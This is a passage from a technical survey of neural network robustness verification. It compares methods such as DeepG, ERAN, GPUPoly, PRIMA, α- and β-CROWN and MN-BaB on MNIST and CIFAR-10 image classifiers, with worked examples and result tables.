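The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.001 for fully connected networks is also very small. It is about a quarter of one brightness step, so the ball around an image contains no other image that an ordinary image file could store. A proof still gives some information about how the network behaves near the image, but it rules out very little that an attacker could do with an image file.

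### Rotated images

Back-substitution starts from a box of inputs, but the rotated versions of an image don't form a box. To compute each pixel of a rotated image, a program finds where that point was in the original and averages the nearest pixels. As the angle changes, each pixel's value follows its own curve, and all of them depend on the same angle. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes robustness to rotation as intrinsically much harder to verify than the usual kind, because the pixel values vary so nonlinearly.

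Singh and colleagues ran an interval analysis on the rotation program to get a lower and an upper bound for every pixel over a range of angles, then passed the resulting box to DeepPoly. Over a wide range, the box is far too large because it contains images that combine one pixel from a left-leaning digit with another from a right-leaning one, so they split the range. They tested this on an image of a 3 in which every pixel could change by up to 0.001 before the image was rotated by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees.

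| Boxes given to DeepPoly | Angle intervals used to compute each box | Total time | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 6 min | No |
| 220 | 300 | 8 min | Yes |

In the successful attempt, each box covered half a degree. The researchers computed each box by analysing 300 smaller intervals and enclosing the results. The second row shows that precise arithmetic doesn't help if a single box has to cover the whole range. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first proof of robustness to rotations that use interpolation, but it covers one image and a network with 610 hidden units.

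Later in 2019, Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the box with something closer to DeepPoly's own bounds. Their system, DeepG, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines that depend on the angle, so the pixels stay linked to one another. It also handles scaling, shearing, translation and combinations of these. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps:

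1. DeepG samples some angles and uses linear programming to fit a line that lies under all the sampled pixel values, as close to them as possible on average. Between the samples, the curve may still dip below the line.
2. It computes a limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change with the angle.
3. It uses this limit to work out the lowest value the gap could reach, splitting the range of angles where the answer is too rough, and then lowers the line by that amount.

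The same procedure gives the upper line, and the analysis then continues with DeepPoly. Fitting a separate line for every pixel is slow, and the repeated splitting in the third step doesn't suit graphics processors (GPUs). Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, who want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, replaced both with direct formulas. Their version runs up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision. The 2024 work on piecewise linear approximation instead uses lines that can bend, which bound each curve more closely, but Cohen and colleagues found that the solver it relies on has trouble with large networks.

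### ERAN

The lab combined its verifiers in one program, *ERAN* (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks). A user supplies a trained network, a dataset such as MNIST, a radius and the name of a domain. For each test image, ERAN checks that the network classifies it correctly, then tries to prove robustness, and if that fails, searches for an adversarial example. It outputs "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" with a counterexample, or "Failed" if it found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

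The choice of domains includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and a GPU version of DeepPoly, along with variants that refine their results with solvers. ERAN accepts fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or max pooling. (A residual network has shortcuts that let a layer's input skip ahead and join a later layer's output.)

ERAN can check more than ℓ∞ balls. With DeepZ, the user can describe the set of inputs as a zonotope. With DeepG, ERAN covers rotations and the other geometric changes. It can also verify deformations in which every pixel moves by a limited distance, with an optional limit on how much neighbouring pixels may move apart. ERAN also checks the safety properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. In its complete mode, where a solver decides the cases that the bounds cannot, these checks took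 1 to 111 seconds on average, depending on the property.

### Running DeepPoly on a GPU

DeepPoly's matrix multiplications seem well suited to a GPU, but standard software for them ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPUPoly, which computes the same bounds as DeepPoly with much less work.

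GPUPoly's first change is to use the structure of convolutions. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the layer before it, which in turn depends on a somewhat larger window of the layer before that. With a 3×3 filter preceded by a 2×2 filter, the windows are 3 and then 4 neurons wide. GPUPoly calculates the size and position of each window in advance and multiplies only the entries inside it, instead of a huge matrix of mostly zeros. In a residual network, it substitutes backwards along the two branches separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet.

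The other change is to skip back-substitution where it can't help. If a quick interval analysis already shows that a ReLU is stable, DeepPoly will treat it exactly, and tighter bounds would make no difference. In the example, interval analysis places x7 in [0, 4]. That is looser than DeepPoly's [0, 3], but it is enough to show that x9 = x7, and the final bound on x11 is still 5.5. In that layer, only x8 needs back-substitution. GPUPoly checks again periodically during back-substitution and drops neurons once it finds they are stable. It also accounts for rounding errors, which roughly doubles the memory it needs.

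For a DiffAI-trained CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, GPUPoly cut the median time per image to 4.5 milliseconds, from 309 seconds for DeepPoly on a 14-core processor. This made it practical to use all 10,000 test images instead of 100. On an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons and no robust training, GPUPoly proved 8,885 of the 9,901 correctly classified images robust at a radius of 8/255, taking about a quarter of a second per image.

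For the largest residual networks, Müller and colleagues used the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius ε | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 0.017 s |
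| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 0.035 s |

The paper's abstract highlights the last row, a proof for a network of almost a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds. The proof is this fast largely because DiffAI training leaves few unstable ReLUs, so GPUPoly can skip most of the back-substitution, but the resulting network classifies only 36 percent of the images correctly. The PGD-trained ResNet18 is far more accurate, but takes more than 20,000 times as long to verify as its DiffAI counterpart, at a radius of only half a brightness step. In a poster with the same title as the paper, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly has the same running time as DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks.

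Müller and colleagues also ran CROWN-IBP, a relative of CROWN that needs less computation but proves less. On the two PGD-trained networks, it proved no images robust, while GPUPoly proved 1,299. On ResNet34, it proved 126, compared with GPUPoly's 229. The extra computation for full back-substitution was therefore worthwhile even on networks trained to be easy to verify. But GPUPoly computes the same bounds as DeepPoly, so it returns "unknown" wherever DeepPoly would, no matter how fast the hardware is.

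## How much do tighter relaxations gain?

When DeepPoly's final bound is too loose, one remedy is to enclose the ReLUs more tightly. The obvious first step is to restore the lower line that DeepPoly discards.

### The triangle

With both lower lines, an unstable ReLU has three inequalities, which form the triangle relaxation:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

The triangle is the tightest convex shape because its corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the ReLU's graph. A convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points, so every convex shape that contains the graph also contains the triangle.

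A linear programming (LP) solver can use both of a ReLU's lower lines at once, which back-substitution can't. The LP has a variable for each neuron, an equation for each affine neuron and three inequalities for each unstable ReLU, and the solver finds the largest output that satisfies them all. In the example, the LP bound is 5.5, the same as DeepPoly's, because the constraints allow x1 = x2 = 1 with x5 = 2 and x6 = 1, which gives x7 = 3, x8 = 1, x10 = 1.5 and x11 = 5.5.

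### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* how much verifiers of this kind could gain at best. DeepZ, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and CROWN all relax one ReLU at a time, so none of them can be tighter than an LP with a triangle for every ReLU. They also proved that a family of verifiers based on the dual problem, a standard reformulation in optimisation, has the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

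To measure it, they solved the LP exactly. This takes two more LPs for each hidden neuron, one for each of the bounds l and u that define its triangle. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They also ran a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter and a mixed-integer solver for comparison. A mixed-integer program is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each unstable ReLU has a variable that is 0 if the ReLU is off and 1 if it is on, which makes the encoding exact.

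The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column is empirical accuracy under PGD.

| Training | Radius ε | Fast method | Exact triangles | Mixed-integer solver | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 84.1 |
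| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 |

In these four rows, exact triangles close 26 to 44 percent of the gap between the fast method and the mixed-integer solver. The solver had a one-hour limit per problem and timed out on some images in the first three rows, so the true gap there may be larger.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest radius they could certify on ten images from each dataset, and they included convolutional networks. On MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, the PGD attack first succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified radius. On CIFAR-10 the factor was 1.5 to 2. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, since a better one might succeed at a smaller radius.

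The full LP can gain little over DeepPoly for the extra computing time it takes. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an ETH MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons. The full LP proved 307 images robust and took 47 minutes per image, while DeepPoly proved 259 and took 6 seconds per image.

### Solving exactly for selected neurons

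One way past the barrier is to use the exact encoding for only part of the network. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) did this with RefineZono in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*. RefineZono starts from DeepZ's zonotopes and uses a solver to tighten l and u, the bounds on a ReLU's input. Tighter bounds shrink DeepZ's parallelogram and sometimes show that the ReLU is stable.

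In the example, a mixed-integer solver would find that x7 never exceeds 2, whereas DeepPoly's bound was 3. Since x8 never exceeds 2 either, x11 is at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. This bound is the true maximum, and it proves both claims.

Mixed-integer problems get harder to solve in deeper layers, so on the fully connected MNIST networks RefineZono uses them for layers 2 to 4 and LPs with the triangle relaxation after that. It ranks neurons by the width of their interval and the total size of their outgoing weights, and gives the top-ranked neurons the most solver time, which is one second each on those networks. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid but looser bound. When the researchers reversed the ranking on one network, RefineZono could no longer prove two of the images it had proved before.

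On the first 100 test images, RefineZono proved robustness for more images than DeepPoly on six of ten networks and for the same number on the other four. RefineZono takes longer but sometimes proves no more. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, both verifiers proved 46 percent, but DeepPoly took 0.6 seconds per image and RefineZono took 765.

RefineZono can also pass the whole problem to the mixed-integer solver, which makes the analysis complete. The solver needs initial bounds for every neuron. On a small MNIST network, the complete analysis was fastest with zonotope bounds, although LP bounds are more precise. It took 28 seconds per image with zonotope bounds, 35 with LP bounds and 123 with interval bounds.

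### Relaxing several ReLUs together

The triangles lose precision in the example because they treat x5 and x6 separately. The inputs to x5 and x6 are x3 and x4, which each range over [−2, 2]. But x3 + x4 equals 2·x1 and x3 − x4 equals 2·x2, so the sum and the difference also stay in [−2, 2]. The possible pairs (x3, x4) therefore fill the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2, while the triangles are based on the square around it.

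For any number v, 2·max(0, v) − v = |v|. We can therefore write the diamond as a linear constraint on the two ReLUs together:

2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, use this constraint to introduce their verifier, kPoly. To see what it excludes, fix an input and plot x5 against x6:

| Input (x1, x2) | True (x5, x6) | Allowed by two triangles | Left by the joint constraint |
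|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | The segment from (2, 0) to (2, 1) | Only (2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | The square from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) | Only (1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | The square from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | The half with x5 + x6 ≤ 1 |

The first row is the case behind the bound of 5.5. Dividing the joint constraint by 2 gives x5 + x6 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, and the rest follows from DeepPoly's line for x10:

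x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2

= x5 + 0.5·(x5 + x6) + 2

≤ 2 + 1 + 2 = 5

The last row can't be improved. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the outputs (1, 1) and (0, 0), so any convex shape that contains both input-output pairs must also allow the output (0.5, 0.5) at the midpoint input, (0, 0). *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, although splitting the input region can restore completeness.

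For a group of k ReLUs, kPoly first uses DeepPoly to bound every sum and difference of their inputs, which gives 3^k − 1 constraints. Each ReLU can be on or off, so the group has 2^k combinations, and the ReLUs are linear within each one. kPoly computes the result for each combination and then the convex hull of the results, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. An LP solver combines the constraints from all the groups.

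On an MNIST network with layers of 200 neurons, the box around the outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The volume is the product of ten output ranges, so each range shrank by a factor of only about eight on average from triangles to groups of three.

### A rival from Google

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, most of them at Google, got past the barrier while still handling one ReLU at a time. They relax the ReLU together with the weighted sum before it, as a function of all the sum's inputs. In the example, x6 = max(0, x1 − x2), and x1 is at most 1, so x6 ≤ 1 − x2. Similarly, x5 ≤ 1 + x2. Adding these gives x7 ≤ 2, and the bound on x11 is again 5, without any joint constraint.

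A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities like these, but the researchers give a linear-time procedure that finds the one a candidate solution violates most. Their verifier OptC2V adds such inequalities to the triangle LP, while FastC2V uses at most one per neuron in DeepPoly's back-substitution. FastC2V proved more images than the full triangle LP on six of seven networks. On the network where the LP proved 307 images at 47 minutes per image, FastC2V proved 392 at 57 seconds per image.

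The weakness of this approach is that it treats the inputs to each sum as a box. The inputs do form a box in the example's first layer, but in later layers they depend on each other, which a box cannot represent.

### Making groups affordable

kPoly could use only a few groups of ReLUs with little overlap because it computed exact convex hulls, and a single hull for four ReLUs takes several minutes. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to less than 50 milliseconds by computing a slightly larger shape.

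PRIMA splits a group's input region by the sign of each input, then recombines the pieces one output at a time, so that most of the computation happens in fewer dimensions. Each step requires the convex hull of two shapes, which PRIMA computes in a dual description where faces become corners and the hull becomes an intersection. The standard method adds one constraint at a time, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. PRIMA adds all the constraints at once, which is much faster but can miss some corners. Each missed corner removes a face from the original shape, which can only make that shape larger, so the analysis stays sound. The result is exact in up to three dimensions.

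The researchers found it best to use the time saved for many overlapping groups of three rather than for larger groups. The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 images were proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column gives the number of images for which no attack succeeded, which is the most any verifier could prove robust.

| Network and radius | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | Limit |
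|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, 0.026 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100, 0.026 | 182 (0.4 s) | 304 (411 s) | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200, 0.015 | 292 (0.5 s) | 341 (570 s) | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200, 0.015 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
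| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) | 436 (55 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, DiffAI, 0.3 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (5.5 s) | 790 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, PGD, 2/255 | 359 (4 s) | 347 (716 s) | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 458 (16 s) | 481 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, PGD, 2/255 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) | not reported | 482 (128 s) | 550 |
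| CIFAR-10, residual, Wong and Kolter, 8/255 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) | not reported | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. PRIMA can be faster than DeepPoly running on a CPU because it tries a fast analysis first, which on convolutional networks is GPUPoly. RefineZono verifies fewer images than DeepPoly on three of the last four networks, probably because it builds on DeepZ's weaker bounds.

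The gains are largest for the five networks without robust training. On the small convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA proves robustness for four times as many images as DeepPoly. On the residual network, DeepPoly already proves robustness for all but five of the images where a proof is possible.

PRIMA also refines neuron bounds as RefineZono does, so not all of its lead comes from joint constraints. Müller and colleagues separated the effects on the first 100 images for the first network in the table:

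| Method | Proved with triangles only | Proved with groups of three added |
|---|---|---|
| No further refinement | 21 (2.6 s) | 28 (17 s) |
| LP refinement of neuron bounds | 27 (24 s) | 45 (99 s) |

Joint constraints add 7 images on their own and 18 when the solver also uses them to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. Mixed-integer encodings of the second layer and the last two layers raise the total to 60, at 189 seconds per image.

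### Tighter bounds or more cases?

A verifier could instead spend its time splitting the problem into cases, with one unstable ReLU fixed as on or off in each, and bounding every case cheaply. β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, does this on a GPU. Müller and colleagues compared it with PRIMA on 100 images for each of two CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255:

| Network | β-CROWN | PRIMA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
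| 6,244 neurons, mixed normal and PGD training | 43 (209 s) | 57 (53 s) | 68 |
| 16,634 neurons, PGD training | 46 (234 s) | 43 (260 s) | 81 |

PRIMA does clearly better on the smaller network and slightly worse on the larger one, but two networks are too few to show which verifier is better. On the larger network, PRIMA's bottleneck is its LP solver, which runs on a CPU. In an earlier version of the paper, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) also reported β-CROWN ahead on the two PGD-trained networks in the long table, by 462 images to 446 and by 493 to 483. They left these results out of the published version, saying that they couldn't run the public release of β-CROWN on those networks without soundness issues.

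If a quickly computed bound narrowly fails to prove a property, a few splits may be enough, and a GPU can process many of the resulting cases at once. If the bound fails by a wide margin and many ReLUs are unstable, the number of cases can double with every further split, while a tighter relaxation improves the bound for all of them. This suggests that tighter relaxations should work better than more splitting on networks without robust training, provided the networks are small enough for the solver.

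Splitting also works less well for sigmoid and tanh, which don't become linear once their input's sign is known. On a tanh network with layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA proved 52 of 98 images robust, compared with 18 for DeepPoly, but it took 186 seconds per image instead of 0.4. For ReLU networks, the lab's later MN-BaB combines splitting with joint constraints inside each case, so it needs fewer cases.

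## How does branch and bound settle the undecided cases?

Branch and bound divides a problem that a verifier can't decide into smaller cases and bounds each case separately. It dates from 1960 as a method for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, credit Rudy Bunel and colleagues with showing in 2018 that many earlier complete verifiers fit this one framework. For a ReLU network, it works as follows:

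1. Compute a bound on the output over the whole region.
2. If the bound proves the property, stop. If the network violates the property at some input tried along the way, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and create two cases, one in which its input is negative and one in which it isn't.
4. Treat each case as a new problem and go back to step 1.

Every input belongs to one of the cases, so the property holds if it holds in all of them. Splitting helps because, within each case, the chosen ReLU either always outputs 0 or always outputs its input, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

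The method is complete for ReLU networks because a network has finitely many ReLUs to split. Once all of them are split, linear programming can solve each case exactly. There can be exponentially many cases, though, so in practice a verifier has a time limit and may still return "unknown". Verifiers can also split other activation functions, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes, but the search is not complete for curved ones such as sigmoid.

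### The example in three cases

DeepPoly's upper bound on x11 is 5.5, which leaves the claim that x11 is below 5.25 undecided. The unstable ReLUs are those with inputs x3, x4 and x8. Suppose the verifier splits on x3. If x3 is negative, the bound falls to 3. If it isn't, the bound remains 5.5, so the verifier also splits that case on x4.

| Case | What follows | Bound on x11 |
|---|---|---|
| x3 negative | x5 = 0, so x11 = x6 + 1 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 2 | 3 |
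| x3 and x4 both non-negative | x7 = 2·x1 and x8 = 2·x2, so x11 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 + 2 | 5 |
| x3 non-negative, x4 negative | x6 = 0 and x7 = x8 = x3, so x11 = 2·x3 + 1 | 5 |

All three bounds are below 5.25, which proves the claim. The verifier never had to split on x8.

The search can end even sooner when the claim is false. One example is the claim that x11 is below 4.5. DeepPoly's upper bound on x11, x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, is highest at the input (1, 1). Running the network on that input gives x11 = 5, so the input is a counterexample, found before any split.

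### Which ReLU to split

If the verifier had split on x4 first, two cases would have been enough. With x4 negative, x11 = 2·x5 + 1, which is at most 5. With x4 non-negative, x6 equals x4 exactly and back-substitution gives 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 3.5, which is also at most 5. Splitting on x4 works because all the excess in the original bound came from x6.

A verifier has no obvious way to determine this in advance. x3 and x4 have the same range, and x5 has a larger coefficient in the bound than x6 (1.5 versus 0.5), so a rule based on these numbers would pick x3. In a large network, a useless split near the start leaves the verifier with the same hard problem twice. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) says that scalability depends crucially on the choice of neuron.

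A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bound and picks the ReLU with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses this estimate to shortlist a few ReLUs, computes bounds for the two cases of each, and picks the ReLU with the best result. In the example, splitting x3 would give a worst case of 5.5 and splitting x4 would give 5, so FSB would choose x4.

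A verifier can also split the input region by halving the range of one input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that handles tens of thousands of the resulting subregions at once. Input splitting suits controllers with a handful of inputs, but it is impractical for images because the number of subregions grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

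### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Most early verifiers of this kind solved a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to run on a GPU. Xu and colleagues replaced most of these linear programs with back-substitution, which a GPU can do for hundreds of cases in one batch. Back-substitution gives looser bounds, so to compensate they tuned the lines that bound the ReLUs from below, a method now known as α-CROWN.

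DeepPoly and CROWN fix the slope α of each lower line at 0 or 1, but any value in between is also valid. α-CROWN computes how the final bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. Every intermediate bound is sound, so α-CROWN can stop at any time.

In the example, if both first-layer ReLUs have the same lower slope α, the bound on x11 is 5 + α when α is above ½ and 5.5 when it is below. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1, α-CROWN's steps would improve the bound from 6 to 5.5. They can't improve it further, because α-CROWN still relaxes one ReLU at a time and 5.5 is the tightest bound possible with triangle relaxations.

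Xu and colleagues found that the tuned bounds can still be tighter than those from the linear programs that earlier verifiers solved. Those programs used fixed bounds l and u on each hidden neuron, usually from a quick analysis. α-CROWN also tunes the slopes used to compute l and u, which tightens the relaxation.

However, replacing linear programming entirely would make the search incomplete. When x3 is non-negative and x4 is negative, x11 = 2·x3 + 1 = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1, which is at least 1. But back-substitution ends at the inputs and ignores the condition on x3, so it uses the expression's minimum over the whole square, which is −3. No ReLU is left to split, so back-substitution on this case alone could never prove that x11 is positive. (DeepPoly proves it without splitting, but this isn't possible in general.) Xu and colleagues therefore kept a linear-programming solver for when the search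 gets stuck.

### β-CROWN: keeping the split conditions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for the solver. In the case above, x3 is non-negative, so subtracting β·x3 for any β ≥ 0 can only make the expression smaller. The result is still a valid lower bound:

x11 ≥ 2·x3 + 1 − β·x3 = (2 − β)(x1 + x2) + 1 ≥ 1 − 2·|2 − β|

This gives the old bound of −3 when β = 0 and a bound of 1, which is exact, when β = 2. β-CROWN attaches a multiplier like this to every split and tunes all of them together with the slopes. If no input satisfies all the conditions of a case, raising the multipliers can push the bound up without limit, and the verifier can discard the case.

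Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with the split conditions. They also proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. Each case needs only matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound thousands at once, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes.

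The next table shows the effect on 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per property. Some of the runs were timed on other groups' machines, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Branching rule | Average time | Average number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for each case | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN with occasional linear programs | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
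| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same branching rule, β-CROWN went through 500 times as many branches as the first method in a tenth of the time. On a deeper network, the average time fell from 2,751 seconds to less than 6.

Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on the networks that the ETH group had used for PRIMA. On the small convolutional MNIST network, it proved 727 of 1,000 images robust in 7 seconds each. For PRIMA they quote 598 images at 42 seconds each, from an October 2021 version of its paper; the published version reports 640 images. This network had no robust training, so fast splitting can beat tighter relaxations even on such networks, at least at this size. β-CROWN also did better on the four fully connected MNIST networks, proving 699 images robust on the first of them against PRIMA's 510. But on those four it used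 most of its allotted time to solve mixed-integer programs for the hidden neurons' bounds, so the improvement may not be due to splitting alone.

### MN-BaB: joint constraints inside each case

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues at ETH built MN-BaB, described in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), by adding PRIMA's joint constraints to branch and bound. PRIMA had passed those constraints to a linear-programming solver on a CPU. MN-BaB instead gives each constraint a multiplier γ, as β-CROWN does for splits, and tunes all the parameters of its bounds on a GPU.

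In the example, the joint constraint on the first two ReLUs is 2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2. During back-substitution, DeepPoly reaches x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2. Moving all the terms of the constraint to one side gives an expression that is never negative, so adding γ times that expression keeps the upper bound valid. With γ = ¼, the x6 terms cancel:

x11 ≤ 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 + ¼·(2 − 2·x5 − 2·x6 + x3 + x4)

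= x5 + 0.5·x1 + 2.5

≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3.5

≤ 5

This proves the claim without any splits or a solver.

MN-BaB also has its own branching rule, called active constraint score (ACS). After tuning, the bound depends heavily on constraints with large multipliers. ACS adds up how strongly each ReLU's input and output enter these constraints, and splits the ReLU with the highest total. A further adjustment divides the score by the estimated amount of computation the split requires. Splitting a ReLU in an early layer means recomputing the bounds of all later layers, so a slightly less promising ReLU near the output may be the better choice.

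Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with β-CROWN and with ERAN, which here combines PRIMA with some mixed-integer programming. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images proved robust, with the average time in brackets. The upper limit is again the percentage of images on which no attack succeeded.

| Network and radius | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, 2/255 | 48.2 (128 s) | 50.3 (55 s) | 51.5 (37 s) | 55.0 |
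| ResNet6-B, 1/255 | 66 (49 s) | 67 (106 s) | 67 (38 s) | 71 |
| ResNet6-A, 1/255 | 45 (115 s) | 52 (263 s) | 55 (171 s) | 75 |
| ResNet8-A, 1/255 | 11 (363 s) | 18 (497 s) | 23 (371 s) | 70 |

The gain of up to 28 percent cited in the paper's abstract comes from the last row, where MN-BaB verified 23 images instead of 18, out of only 100 tested. Its lead in the first row disappears if one uses the 51.6 percent that Wang and colleagues report in the final version of their paper. MN-BaB's clearest advantage is on ResNet6-A and ResNet8-A, the two residual networks with lighter regularisation, but many images remain undecided even there.

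On some older benchmarks, neither method was the best choice. For the small convolutional MNIST network, ERAN verified all 732 images for which a proof was possible, while MN-BaB verified at most 710. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that researchers should test new verifiers on more accurate and less regularised networks.

They also switched the parts of MN-BaB on one at a time, using 100 images for each of two networks with the same architecture:

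| Version | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no joint constraints | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| Joint constraints only | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| Splitting only, with BaBSR | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| Both, with BaBSR | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| Both, with ACS | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
| Both, with ACS and cost adjustment | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

Joint constraints alone do almost as well as splitting alone, in a small fraction of the time. Adding them to the search reduces the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but on ResNet6-A it yields only 5 more proofs. Choosing better places to split yields another 8.

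### Cutting planes

The group behind β-CROWN soon added constraints that span multiple neurons too. Its verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with several later methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists cutting planes among them, along with mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any values the network can produce. PRIMA's joint constraints are cutting planes. An extension called GCP-CROWN accepts cutting planes from any source, such as a mixed-integer solver, and handles them with multipliers.

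*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which derives constraints called cutting planes from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that switch on ReLUs A, B and C. Any counterexample must then switch off at least one of the three. This constraint helps little, because the search would never return to that exact combination anyway. But if C had no influence on the proof, the constraint can leave C out and rule out every case with A and B on. BICCOS scores each ReLU's influence to find which ones it can leave out, and can produce hundreds of useful cutting planes in one run.

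*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on the same hardware. On an MNIST network trained with PGD, BICCOS raised the share of images proved robust from 71 to 76 percent, against a limit of 76.5 percent. On oval22, a competition benchmark of 30 properties, β-CROWN proved 20 and BICCOS proved 25. MN-BaB proved 19 in the 2022 competition.

### Clip-and-Verify

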